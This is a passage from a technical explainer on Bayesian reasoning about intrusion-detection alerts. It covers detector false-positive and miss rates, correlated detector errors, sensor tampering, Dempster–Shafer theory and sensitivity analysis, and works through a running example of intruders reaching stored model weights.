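Whatever their source, both rates must come from the same detector settings. A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so no single setting would give both the true-positive rate of a sensitive setting and the false-positive rate of a strict one.

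### Why miss rates are the hardest

A team can check a false alarm because it leaves a record, but a missed intrusion leaves no alert to label, so the team learns about it only if something else reveals it.

At NCSA, network alerts picked up seven of the 11 known successful attacks. Users reported two of the others, and other tools or people outside the team revealed the remaining two. That gives a true-positive rate of 64%, but with only 11 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%. The 11 also include only attacks that somebody eventually found. If another 11 went undiscovered, the true-positive rate would be 7 out of 22, or 32%.

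Even the detected attacks were mostly noticed late. The break-in to the database server triggered no alert, and the first alert came when the intruder used the server to scan 250 outside machines. Yang and colleagues point out that an intruder who had stayed inactive after breaking in would have been hard to detect. The detector's true-positive rate may be high for "the intruder scans other machines" but is much lower for "the intruder controls this server".

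The detection rate also depends on who is attacking, so Kim and Dán give each type of attacker a separate probability of triggering each alert. Suppose a detector catches 90% of careless intruders and 30% of skilled ones. If one intruder in five is skilled, the average is 78%, and an estimate based on past incidents would be close to that. For a target that mainly attracts skilled intruders, as stored model weights might, the rate would be closer to 30%, and the absence of an alert would be much weaker evidence of safety.

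### An upper limit on the false-positive rate

A detector that has never raised a false alarm still has a false-positive rate above zero, but its quiet record sets an upper limit.

Suppose the detector raised no alarms in n independent windows, all of them clean. If its false-positive rate is f, the probability of such a record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

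(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sensor raises no false alarms in n windows, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be less than one in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With one false alarm in the n windows, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

A year without a false alarm gives a limit of 3/52, or 5.8% per week. To support the 1% used for the traffic detector in the running example, the team would need 299 weeks without a false alarm, or almost six years. Counting days instead of weeks doesn't help, because the limit of 3/365, or 0.8% per day, adds up to nearly 6% over seven days.

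Combining records from similar machines helps if the sensor node refers to one machine. If a hundred laptops raise no false alarms in a year, the 5,200 laptop-weeks give an upper limit of 0.06% on the false-positive rate per laptop per week. But laptops with the same software may all raise a false alarm after the same update, so the number of independent windows is smaller than 5,200. A year without false alarms before a major update may also be a poor guide to the year after it.

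The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. Moon and colleagues derive a related figure, the average false-alarm rate for detectors whose alarm threshold is the highest score among N clean examples. If the next clean example comes from the same source, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(N + 1). For N = 52, this is 1.9%, about a third of the upper limit. In one of their tests, setting the threshold from smaller samples of clean data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with the same model and test data.

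The same formula gives an upper limit on the miss rate when n is the number of independent intrusions and the detector caught them all. Catching ten out of ten is consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%. To bring the limit below 5%, the detector would have to catch 59 intrusions without missing any. At the rate NCSA recorded successful attacks, 59 intrusions would take more than 20 years to occur.

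## Detectors that do not err independently

Even if each detector's error rates are accurate, combining them can give a wrong answer when several detectors alert together. Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true state, an error by one detector doesn't change the probability of an error by another. The assumption fails if, for example, in a week without an intruder, a false alarm from one detector makes a false alarm from another more likely.

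Real detectors often do not err independently. Two products may use the same feed of attack signatures, the patterns that identify known attacks, so one bad signature causes the same false alarm in both. A harmless software update can set off several detectors on the same day, and a single packet can match many rules and produce an alert for each.

Detectors can also miss the same attacks. In the StealthCup competition, 11 of the 32 attack techniques triggered no alert from any of seven detector configurations. If the seven had missed techniques independently and equally often, each would have had to miss about 86% of them to produce this result. More likely, some techniques leave little for any detector to find.

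### Two alerts about the same credentials

After the laptop alert in the running example, the probability of stolen credentials, C, is 13.7%. Suppose the company has two credentials detectors, each with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and both alert. If they err independently, their combined likelihood ratio is 30 × 30 = 900, and that probability rises to 99.3%.

Now suppose that half of each detector's false alarms come from a shared trigger, such as a maintenance job that logs in to many machines and always sets off both detectors. The trigger occurs in 1% of weeks. In the other weeks, each detector raises a false alarm of its own with probability 0.0101, which keeps its overall rate at 0.02. Then

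P(both alert | no theft) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101² ≈ 0.0101

This is 25 times the 0.0004 that independence would give. If the detectors still catch thefts independently, both alert in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of weeks with a theft. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 36 instead of 900, and C rises to only 85%, compared with 82.7% after an alert from one detector alone.

| Readings from the two detectors | C if false alarms are independent | C if half are shared |
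|---|---|---|
| Both alert | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Only one alerts | 66.1% | 79.4% |
| Neither alerts | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Assuming independence overstates the evidence from two alerts and understates the evidence from a lone alert. Half of all false alarms would have involved both detectors, so a lone alert is less likely to be false than independence implies.

Even if only 10% of each detector's false alarms are shared, the likelihood ratio of two alerts falls from 900 to 155. If all of them are shared, a second alert lowers C from 82.7% to 74.1%, because the second detector always alerts when the first gives a false alarm but alerts in only 60% of real thefts.

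Shared misses likewise make silence weaker evidence against compromise. If half of each detector's misses come from evasions that defeat both, silence from the pair lowers C to 4.0%, instead of the 2.6% it would reach if the misses were independent.

These overlaps also affect whether a second detector is worth buying. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated the expected cost of errors when a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. In their example, adding an identical, independent detector cuts the expected cost per network session from 0.009 to less than 0.003 times the cost of a false alarm. They suggest that two detectors might be independent if they use completely different methods. If the detectors had half of their misses in common, the formula would give about 0.006, so the second detector would save much less.

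### Counting shared evidence once

The simplest remedy is to merge alerts from the same event before updating. Suppose one packet matches three of the laptop detector's rules. If the team treats the three alerts as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, the probability that an intruder controls the laptop rises from 5% to 99.5%. If the team merges them into one alert with a ratio of 16, the probability rises to 45.7%. The merged alert needs its own error rates, as a merged attack step does.

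Merging can also work for separate products that overlap heavily. If the team replaces the two credentials detectors with one sensor node that is true when either alerts, an alert raises C to about 82%. That is close to the correct figures of 79% for one alert and 85% for two. Merging would lose more accuracy if the detectors were nearly independent.

Alerts from one detector can also depend on each other over time. A harmless program that sets off the laptop detector this week may still be installed next week. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, model this by giving each detector error rates that depend on whether it alerted at the previous step. Suppose the laptop detector's false-positive rate is 60% in the week after a false alarm, while its true-positive rate stays at 80%. A repeated alert then has a likelihood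 ratio of only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

**A node for the shared cause** keeps the alerts separate and represents the reason they occur together. In the credentials example, this node is "the maintenance job ran", with a prior of 1% and arrows to both sensor nodes. When both detectors alert, the probability that the job ran rises to 17% and the probability of C rises to 85%, as before. With this node, the team can also use the job's log to update C. If the job ran, it fully explains the alerts and C returns to 13.7%. If it did not, C rises to 99.8%.

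A patent titled *Probabilistic alert correlation* describes a case in which a server malfunction makes normal traffic to the server look suspicious. The system reports the malfunction to the traffic sensors so that this traffic doesn't trigger false alarms. *A Multi-Sensor Model to Improve Automated Attack Detection* (Almgren, Lindqvist and Jonsson, 2008) includes each sensor's status and capability in a Bayesian network for attacks on web servers. This matters when requests are encrypted, because a sensor that cannot read a request will raise no alert about its contents, and the lack of an alert doesn't contradict one from a sensor on the server itself.

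**Estimating joint error rates** means counting how often each combination of alerts occurs in clean windows and during intrusions. The team does not need to know why the detectors err together. Two detectors require three probabilities for each true state, but ten require 1,023, so the method is practical only for small groups. The data are also sparse. If the two credentials detectors erred independently, both would raise a false alarm in the same week about once in 48 years. One such week in the first few years is good evidence of a shared cause, but a few years without one do not establish independence. Joint miss rates are even harder to estimate.

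A machine-learning model can also learn these patterns from past cases. Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) combined alerts from different security systems before judging whether a case was an attack. Their model, which they have put into production, scored 0.998 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Such a model needs labelled examples of attacks, so it is less useful for an attack that has never occurred on the network.

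### Sensors under the intruder's control

An intruder who controls a machine may be able to switch off the sensor on it or alter the sensor's reports. To allow for this, the analyst adds a node for whether someone has tampered with the sensor. The parent of this node is the node for control of the host machine, and the sensor's output depends on both the tampering node and the event being watched.

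Let t be the probability that an intruder who controls the machine silences the sensor before it raises an alert. Then

P(no alert | machine compromised) = t + (1 − t) × miss rate

If half of all intruders silence the laptop detector, the probability of no alert after a takeover rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A quiet week then lowers the probability of a takeover from 5% to 3.2%, instead of 1.1%, while an alert still raises it from 5% to 30%. If every intruder silences the detector, a quiet week provides no reassurance.

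The analyst should leave out this adjustment if the measured miss rate already includes tampering, for example because the testers were allowed to disable sensors in the exercise that produced it. A log showing that the detector was running helps only if the intruder couldn't have forged it.

Tampering can also silence several detectors at once. If they send their alerts through one server, an intruder who controls that server can suppress all the alerts. The detectors' sensor nodes then need a common tampering node, because their silence may have a single cause.

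Andersson and Dán infer which sensors an attacker has falsified in a simulated machine that balances a pole on a moving cart. The machine combines readings from a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor to estimate its position and movement, and a separate detector raises an alert when an estimate looks wrong. One falsified sensor can corrupt several estimates, so their network gives each sensor a hidden node above all the estimates it contributes to. A falsified wheel sensor alone can then explain simultaneous alerts about position and speed.

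The machine stops using sensors it judges to be falsified. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in every run with the comparison methods and in far fewer runs with this method. But alerts alone could be ambiguous. When an attack on the wheel sensor ended while one on the motion sensor continued, the wheel sensor remained under suspicion because both sensors contribute to the speed estimate. Deliberate test movements helped clear it sooner.

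Andersson and Dán assume that the attacker cannot disable the detector that raises the alerts. That assumption is much safer for a detector on separate hardware than for one on a laptop the intruder controls.

*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* uses the posterior from an attack graph to decide which sensing agents to trust. It discards readings from any agent whose probability of compromise exceeds 50% and gives full weight to readings from the others. With a tampering node, the weight of a reading instead falls gradually as tampering becomes more likely.

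### Dempster–Shafer theory

Some researchers reject the Bayesian approach because they doubt that anyone can supply a sensible prior. *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zomlot, Sundaramurthy and colleagues, 2011) uses a generalisation of probability theory that can assign belief to "don't know". For a coin of unknown bias, a Bayesian with no other information gives heads and tails 50% each. In Dempster–Shafer theory, all the belief can go to "heads or tails", with none to either side alone.

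In the same way, a weak alert might give 10% of belief to "attack", 90% to "don't know" and none to "no attack". Zomlot and colleagues consider this more natural than treating the alert as a 90% probability of no attack. They take the weights from the documentation for Snort's detection rules. An alert gets 0.01 if the rule's description suggests that an attack is "unlikely", 0.33 for "possible", 0.66 for "likely" and 0.99 for "probable".

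If two independent alerts put weights m₁ and m₂ on the same hypothesis, the combined belief is

1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

This has the same form as noisy-OR. Two "possible" alerts, for instance, give 1 − 0.67² = 0.55.

When alerts are dependent, Zomlot and colleagues estimate an overlap factor, r, from the weight of the signatures that two pieces of evidence share. Their rule amounts to reducing the weaker piece's m₁ to (1 − r) × m₁ before combining the two, so only the new part of that evidence counts. If the overlap is complete, the weaker piece adds nothing.

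In one example, a computer appears to be probing two others, which suggests that an intruder controls it. Two signatures with weights 0.2 and 0.6 support the first probe, and their combined weight is 0.68. The same 0.6 signature and another with weight 0.01 support the second, and their combined weight is 0.60. Treating the probes as independent would give a belief of 0.87 that an intruder controls the computer, but the overlap rule gives 0.68. Counting each of the three signatures once also gives 0.68, so the correction works well here.

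However, the overlap factor depends on the signatures' identities. The method treats two different signatures as independent even when they respond to the same harmless update, so it would miss the shared trigger in the credentials example.

Zomlot and colleagues tested the method on Snort alerts from the 1998 and 1999 DARPA data. The method separated real alerts from false ones better than the signature weights alone, the highest weight in each group of related alerts, or the standard Dempster–Shafer rule without the overlap correction. The alerts with the highest belief made up about 40% of the total and included about 80% of the real ones. Changing the weights by about 10% made no visible difference to the results.

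They also tried the method on a university department's network of about 200 machines. The administrator found the ranking useful but the numbers hard to interpret, and most of the alerts investigated were false or inconclusive. The tests support the overlap correction but not the choice of Dempster–Shafer theory over Bayes' rule, because none of them compared the method with a Bayesian network.

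### The Bayesian reply

The probability of an attack after several alerts depends on the prior, even if the method for combining them leaves it out. Suppose each of two independent alerts would, on its own, put the probability of an attack at 33%. If the prior was 1%, each alert was strong evidence, and the two together raise the probability to 96%. If the prior was 30%, each was weak evidence, and together they raise it only to 36%. The Dempster–Shafer rule, applied without the prior, gives 0.55 in both cases.

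The weights also depend on the base rate because they describe the share of alerts that are real, even though Zomlot and colleagues call them true-positive rates. An analyst who is unsure of the prior can instead calculate the posterior for several priors and see whether the decision changes.

Zomlot and colleagues' model also differs in leaving out silence, the absence of an expected alert, because they distrust published miss rates and because an attack may be undetectable. Belief in an attack can therefore rise as alerts arrive, but silence cannot lower it. In the running example, this would discard the traffic detector's silence, which lowered the probability that an intruder had reached the weights from 33.4% to 13.2%. Dempster–Shafer theory itself can handle negative evidence. A Bayesian network can represent the same distrust with a high miss rate or a tampering node and still use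 silence as evidence. Their method may be good enough for ranking alerts, but a team that needs the probability of a break-in still needs a prior.

Tabia and Leray (2010), in *Handling IDS' Reliability in Alert Correlation*, use a Bayesian network to account for unreliable alerts. They represent each such alert with what amounts to a sensor node and base its probabilities on the detector's past reliability. The network also has links between different types of activity, learned from past alerts, so it doesn't assume that the activities occur independently.

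The model was trained on one month of Snort alerts from a university campus and tested on the next month's. It had to predict nine types of severe web attack from 27 types of less serious alert. Adding reliability nodes cut false alarms from 29 to 13 a day, but the share of severe attacks predicted fell from 76.9% to 73.9%. The test month contained 13,268 alert sequences followed by a severe attack, so the model with reliability nodes missed about 400 more of them, nearly as many as the false alarms it avoided. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm.

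Tabia and Leray also had the model make no prediction when the probabilities of a severe attack and of none were too close. At one setting, this reduced the false-alarm rate only from 0.74% to 0.65%, while the share of attacks predicted fell to 65.2%.

The test's "severe attacks" were Snort alerts, so some correct predictions may have been predictions of false alarms. Tabia and Leray also lacked the original network traffic, so they could not estimate how often Snort missed an attack. They added reliability nodes only for the three types of alert that caused most of the false alarms. Each of these nodes has its own error rates, so the model would still need a shared-cause node if one harmless program set off several types of alert.

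## How much the answer depends on the assumed error rates

Suppose the traffic detector at the weight store alerts and the team has no other evidence. With the assumed true-positive rate of 0.7 and false-positive rate of 0.01, the probability that an intruder has reached the weights, W, is 44%. Other rates give other answers:

| True-positive rate | W if the false-positive rate is 0.001 | W if it is 0.01 | W if it is 0.1 |
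|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 44% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The false-positive rate matters much more than the true-positive rate because it is the divisor in an alert's likelihood ratio and is usually very small. An estimate of a small number like 0.01 can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes the ratio wrong by the same factor. If the detector catches at least half of all cases, the true-positive rate lies between 0.5 and 1, so a wrong estimate can change the ratio by at most a factor of two. Even a detector that never missed a case would raise W only to 53%.

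For silence, the miss rate decides the answer, because its divisor in the likelihood ratio, one minus the false-positive rate, is close to 1 for any usable detector. After alerts from the laptop and credentials detectors, W is 33.4%, and silence from the traffic detector then lowers it to these values:

| Miss rate | W if the false-positive rate is 0.001 | W if it is 0.01 | W if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
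| 0.05 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.1% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 23.1% | 23.3% | 25.1% |

A team needs an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate to interpret alerts, and of the miss rate to interpret the absence of alerts. The miss rate is harder to measure, so a team that is reassured by a quiet detector is usually relying on the least certain number in the model.

Muñoz-González and colleagues set the false-positive rate to zero in their 2015 paper, and this simplification affects the result. A traffic alert would then put the probability of W at 100%, while a false-positive rate of only one in a thousand lowers it to 89%. Access to the weights is so rare that even very infrequent false alarms are a serious alternative explanation for an alert.

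### When the ranking is stable

Aguessy and colleagues tested their model's sensitivity on a real network of 11 virtual machines with about a hundred vulnerabilities. They varied each error rate from 0 to 30% in six scenarios that combined alerts, silences and missing sensors differently along a three-step attack. The false-negative rate had almost no effect. The false-positive rate had a moderate effect, mostly between 0 and 5%, and the effect grew with the number of alerts. The likelihood ratio for alerts predicts this pattern, because raising the false-positive rate from 0 to 5% changes the ratio far more than raising it from 25% to 30%.

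The small effect of the false-negative rate is more surprising, because in one scenario a sensor raises no alert during a successful step. At a false-negative rate of zero, the missing alert should rule that step out. Aguessy and colleagues calculate a separate network for each possible starting point of the attack and report the highest probability for each machine, so a network that starts after the missed step may hide the effect.

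Aguessy and colleagues found that changing either error rate did not alter the ranking of the machines by probability of compromise. They call this comforting, since security staff use the ranking to decide where to look first. But they gave every sensor the same rates and changed them for all sensors at once. In the running example, the ranking does change with the false-positive rate. After a traffic alert with a false-positive rate of 1%, the weight store has a 44% probability of compromise and the laptop 27%. At a rate of 10%, the laptop ranks first, at 8.2% against 7.2%, because the alert is too weak to outweigh the laptop's higher prior.

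### A network that seemed insensitive

Xie and colleagues conclude that their Bayesian network is not sensitive to its probability tables. They used SamIam, a program that finds which changes to the tables would produce a desired answer. For each answer, they calculated how much a single table entry would have to change to move the probability by 5%, 10% or 15%. In every case, the required change was at least as large as the change in the answer. For example, the network gave an 83.13% probability that the web server was compromised, and moving that probability by 5% required changing a table entry by at least 5%. They take this as support for filling in the tables from a few coarse levels, such as 25%, 75% and 85%.

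In the running example, by contrast, raising only the traffic detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 6% lowers W after an alert from 44% to 11%.

Part of the disagreement may be about units. Xie and colleagues do not specify whether their 5% means percentage points or a proportion of the original value. In proportional terms, the false-positive rate in the running example rises by 500% and the answer falls by 74%, so the change is not amplified. But if their 5% is a proportion, their result offers little reassurance to a team whose estimate of a false-positive rate may be wrong by a factor of six.

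*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011), part of the research behind SamIam, describes an example in which people report that a building is being evacuated, but there is no smoke. The probability that somebody has tampered with the fire alarm is 50%. Lowering the assumed rate of false evacuation reports by about half a percentage point, from 1% to 0.47%, raises that probability to 65%.

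### A limit on how far one rate can move the answer

Chan and Darwiche prove a limit that holds for every Bayesian network, whatever its structure. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If one entry in the table of a true-or-false node changes from θ to θ′, and the probability of interest changes from p to p′ as a result, then

|log-odds(p′) − log-odds(p)| ≤ |log-odds(θ′) − log-odds(θ)|

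When a parameter changes, the odds of the answer cannot change by a larger factor than the odds of the parameter. For example, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 6% multiplies its odds by 6.3 and divides the odds of W by 6, which is just within the limit.

A limit on odds still allows large changes in percentage points. For a small change in the parameter, Chan and Darwiche show that the number of points by which the answer moves, per point of change in the parameter, is at most

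p(1 − p) / θ(1 − θ)

When W, the probability of compromise after an alert, is 44% and the false-positive rate is 1%, each change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate initially moves W by about 2.5 points. W is most sensitive to a parameter when that parameter is near 0 or 1 and W is near 50%, which is what a good detector and a rare intrusion produce after an alert.

The parameters in Xie and colleagues' network are mostly at the other extreme. For an answer of 83%, the formula rules out any amplification of small changes if the parameter is between 17% and 83%, and it allows a factor of only 1.1 at 15% or 85%. Most of their coarse levels fall in or near that range, so the formula nearly guarantees the result they report. For a sensor with a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula allows a factor of up to 3, but their experiments found no amplification there either. This may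 be because the sensor reports an attempt, and once an attempt is almost certain, the probability of a break-in depends mainly on how often the exploit works.

Their finding is therefore believable for their network but does not extend to sensors with low false-positive rates. A more accurate detector has a false-positive rate closer to 0 and a true-positive rate closer to 1, so a small absolute error in those rates matters more.

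Chan and Darwiche's limit is also a useful quick check because it requires no calculation on the network. Suppose the team believes that the traffic detector's false-positive rate is 1% but might be half or twice that. The parameter's odds can then change by a factor of about 2, so the probability of W must be between 28% and 61%. The exact range is almost identical. In other cases, the limit is much larger than the actual change. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the parameter's odds by 11, but if the detector was silent, the odds of W change by a factor of only 1.1.

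The formula also implies that very high and very low answers hardly move in percentage points when the assumed error rates change, which can be misleading for rare events. If the traffic detector is the only evidence and it is silent, W is 0.06% with a miss rate of 0.05 and 0.67% with a miss rate of 0.6. The second risk is only 0.6 points higher, but it is about twelve times as large.

### Several uncertain rates at once

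Xie and colleagues vary one uncertain entry at a time. They acknowledge that the ideal analysis would consider all the uncertain entries together, but they found it extremely difficult to develop. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) notes that analysts most often vary one entry at a time because the computation for several is so complex.

The shortcut can miss a large part of the uncertainty. Suppose all three detectors in the running example alert, which puts W at 97%, and the team then considers false-positive rates ten times higher for two of them:

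| Credentials detector's false-positive rate | Traffic detector's false-positive rate | W after three alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 52% |

The two changes lower W by 6 and 19 points separately but by 45 points together, because when only one alert is weakened, the other still provides strong evidence.

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) measure such combined effects by adding each uncertain table entry to the network as an extra variable and calculating Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the answer among the uncertain entries. One index measures an entry's effect by itself, and another also includes its interactions with the other entries. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the traffic detector's rate accounts for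 about 71% of the variance by itself, the credentials detector's rate for about 20%, and their interaction for the rest. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli found that these indices can differ considerably from the results of changing one entry at a time on a set of standard test networks.

A new alarm threshold changes both a detector's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, so an analysis often needs to vary the two together. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, extend their method to such changes and use it to choose detectors. In one example, two pregnancy tests disagree and the probability of pregnancy is 90%. Raising it to 95% by changing only the blood test's false-positive rate would require reducing that rate from 10% to 5%. If the test's false-negative rate also falls, from 30% to 19.1%, the false-positive rate only has to fall to 5.8%.

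Chan and Darwiche's limit for a change in both rates uses only the larger of the two log-odds changes, which can be too small. If the traffic detector's true-positive rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and its false-positive rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the likelihood ratio of an alert rises from 70 to 900, a factor of 12.9, but the larger change in the odds of the two rates is only a factor of 10.1. Applying the single-parameter limit to each rate in turn and multiplying the factors is safe, but here it allows a factor of 39. For detectors attached to separate parts of the graph, Chan and Darwiche add the log-odds limits, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

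### Rates that nobody knows exactly

Instead of trying different values, a team can describe its uncertainty about a rate with probabilities. For a single reading, only the average then matters. Suppose the traffic detector's false-positive rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The chance of an alert when nobody has reached the weights is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.019 = 0.01

so an alert puts W at 44%, exactly as if the rate were known to be 0.01.

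If W is calculated separately for each possible false-positive rate, the results need to be weighted by the probability of each rate given the alert, because the alert is itself evidence about the detector. An alert is about three times as likely at the higher rate, so once it has arrived, the probability of that rate rises from 50% to 75%. W is 89% at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one, and weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 44% again. A plain average gives 59%, which is too high. The same mistake can occur in a simulation that draws error rates at random, calculates the posterior for each draw and reports the plain average.

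With repeated readings, the spread matters as well. Suppose the credentials detector's false-positive rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.039, which averages to the usual 0.02. The probability of two false alarms in two weeks is then

0.5 × 0.001² + 0.5 × 0.039² = 0.00076

When the false-alarm rate is uncertain but averages 0.02, the probability of two false alarms is about 0.00076, which is 1.9 times the 0.0004 that a fixed rate of 0.02 would give. The first false alarm makes it more likely that the detector is a noisy one, so the chance of a second rises from 2% to 3.8%. For three false alarms, the probability is 3.7 times what the fixed rate would give.

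Uncertainty about the false-positive rate can have a modest effect on the answer. Suppose that credentials were stolen either before both weeks or not at all, that the detector makes a new check for the theft each week, and that its true-positive rate is known to be 0.6. Two alerts raise the probability of stolen credentials from 1.5% to 93% if the false-positive rate is fixed at 0.02, and to 88% if that rate is uncertain.

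Uncertainty about the miss rate has a much larger effect on long periods of silence. If the miss rate is fixed at 0.4, the detector would miss the same theft ten times in a row about once in 9,500 cases. If the miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the average is still 0.4, but ten straight misses would happen about once in 71 cases. Ten quiet weeks are therefore far weaker evidence of safety when the miss rate is uncertain.

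An uncertain error rate makes a detector's errors depend on each other, much as a shared trigger does. The analyst handles it similarly, by adding a node for the rate, with one state for each plausible value and an arrow to every reading from that detector. Each new reading then updates the probabilities of the possible rates along with the rest of the graph.

Kim and Dán's simulations cannot test any of this, because their filter always used the correct rates.

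### Sensitivity by simulation

Recalculating the answer exactly for many sets of inputs may take too long on a large graph. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021), in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, estimate the probabilities by simulating many attacks. They first rearrange the graph so that only nodes without parents are random, such as a node for whether a particular flaw exists. For each simulated attack, they set those nodes to true or false at random and work out what the attacker can reach.

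They compare three ways of taking evidence into account:

- **Probabilistic logic sampling** discards every simulated attack that disagrees with the evidence. For a traffic alert in the running example, it would discard more than 98% of them.
- **Likelihood weighting** fixes the observed nodes at their observed values, simulates the others, and weights each attack by how probable the evidence is in that attack.
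- **Backward simulation** starts at the evidence and samples possible causes, then simulates the remaining nodes forwards.

On a graph of 200 nodes, probabilistic logic sampling was the slowest method even with one piece of evidence, and it ran out of time with more than three. The other two methods ran at similar speeds. In tests on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, likelihood weighting was the faster of the two on the larger graphs, and Matthews and colleagues recommend it for most purposes.

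Likelihood weighting is also convenient for trying different detector error rates, although Matthews and colleagues do not use it for that. A sensor's error rates affect only the weights, so a team can simulate the attacks once and recalculate the weights for each set of rates. But the team needs to simulate enough attacks to estimate rare events. The researchers' speed tests stopped when the error was within 2 or 4 percentage points per node, and both tolerances are larger than W's prior of 1.1%.

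For sensitivity analysis, Matthews and colleagues vary the probabilities of the parentless nodes. One method gives a node a uniform distribution of possible probabilities and measures how widely the answer spreads. Their faster method needs only two simulations per node, one with the node set to true and one with it set to false. The sensitivity is the difference between the two answers. In their example, the attacker's goal is to control a database server:

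| Uncertain condition | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The database server has a known flaw | 0.778 |
| A user visits a malicious website | 0.439 |
| Workstations can connect to the database server | 0.353 |
| The web server can connect to the database server | 0.023 |
| Workstations can connect to the web server | 0.008 |

The ranking agrees with the slower method. If the estimated probability of the database flaw is wrong by 10 percentage points, the probability that the attacker reaches the goal is wrong by 7.8 points.

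That interpretation is correct only before any evidence arrives, when the answer is a straight-line function of each input and the difference between its values at the two ends gives the slope everywhere. Once evidence arrives, the answer is a ratio of two straight-line functions, as Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli explain, and its slope can vary greatly.

In the running example, W after a traffic alert is 96% if an intruder certainly controls the build server and 30% if no intruder does, so the two-simulation method gives a sensitivity of 0.66. At that sensitivity, raising the build server's prior from 2% to 3% would raise W by 0.7 points, but it actually raises W by 5 points, from 44% to 49%. Once alerts have arrived, a team should recalculate the answer at realistic values of each input instead of at the two extremes.

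### Reporting a range

A single figure such as "44%" doesn't show how much the answer depends on uncertain error rates. In *QuADTool*, Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues (2024) criticise existing tools for requiring precise inputs, which are rarely available. Their tool works on attack-defence trees, a related type of model. It accepts statistical estimates and calculates rigorous bounds on the result.

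The first step is to find a plausible range for each rate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a given number of errors. If the traffic detector has raised two false alarms in 200 clean weeks, the estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. With a true-positive rate of 0.7, W after an alert is then between 18% and 87%, despite almost four years of records. If there had been no false alarms, the 3/n limit would give the upper end of the interval, but the lower end would be zero, so the upper end for W would be 100%.

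A team that cannot tell which of its past alerts were false can still find an upper limit on the false-positive rate by counting them all as false. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* did this for mass testing in Slovakia, treating every positive result as false and taking the strictest limit from 79 counties. The method works for any detector that is at least as likely to alert when there is an intruder as when there is not. In the running example, the traffic detector alerts in about 1.8% of all weeks. Using that as the false-positive rate gives a W of 31% after an alert, which is a cautious lower figure. If the record is short, the limit also needs an allowance for chance.

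Predictive values normally have wide ranges when the condition is rare. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that they covered nearly the whole range of probabilities in a study of Santa Clara County, California. The antibody test's false-positive rate was probably between 0.2% and 1.2%. If 1.2% of people had been infected and the test detected 81.8% of them, the chance that a positive result was correct could be anywhere from 45% to 83% because of that uncertainty alone.

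The next step is to recalculate the answer at both ends of each range, first changing one rate at a time and then all of them together. The table shows the results, using invented ranges, for the case in which the laptop and credentials detectors alert and the traffic detector does not, where W is 13.2%.

| Rate | Range | Resulting range for W |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, true-positive | 0.7 to 0.9 | 12.9% to 13.4% |
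| Laptop, false-positive | 0.02 to 0.1 | 11.6% to 14.4% |
| Credentials, true-positive | 0.4 to 0.8 | 11.9% to 14.0% |
| Credentials, false-positive | 0.01 to 0.04 | 10.8% to 14.8% |
| Traffic, miss rate | 0.1 to 0.5 | 4.8% to 20.2% |
| Traffic, false-positive | 0.005 to 0.02 | 13.1% to 13.3% |
| All six together | | 2.3% to 24.2% |

The team could report this as "about 13%, with a plausible range of 2% to 24%", along with the rates it assumed. The last row is a deliberately cautious case, since all six rates are unlikely to be at their worst values at once. The table also shows that the traffic detector's miss rate is the most useful one to measure more accurately. The other two detectors' error rates matter less, partly because stolen credentials are already probable and do not guarantee access to the weights.

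Reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior also helps, because readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own. The interval from the 200 weeks of records gives a traffic alert a likelihood ratio between about 20 and 580.

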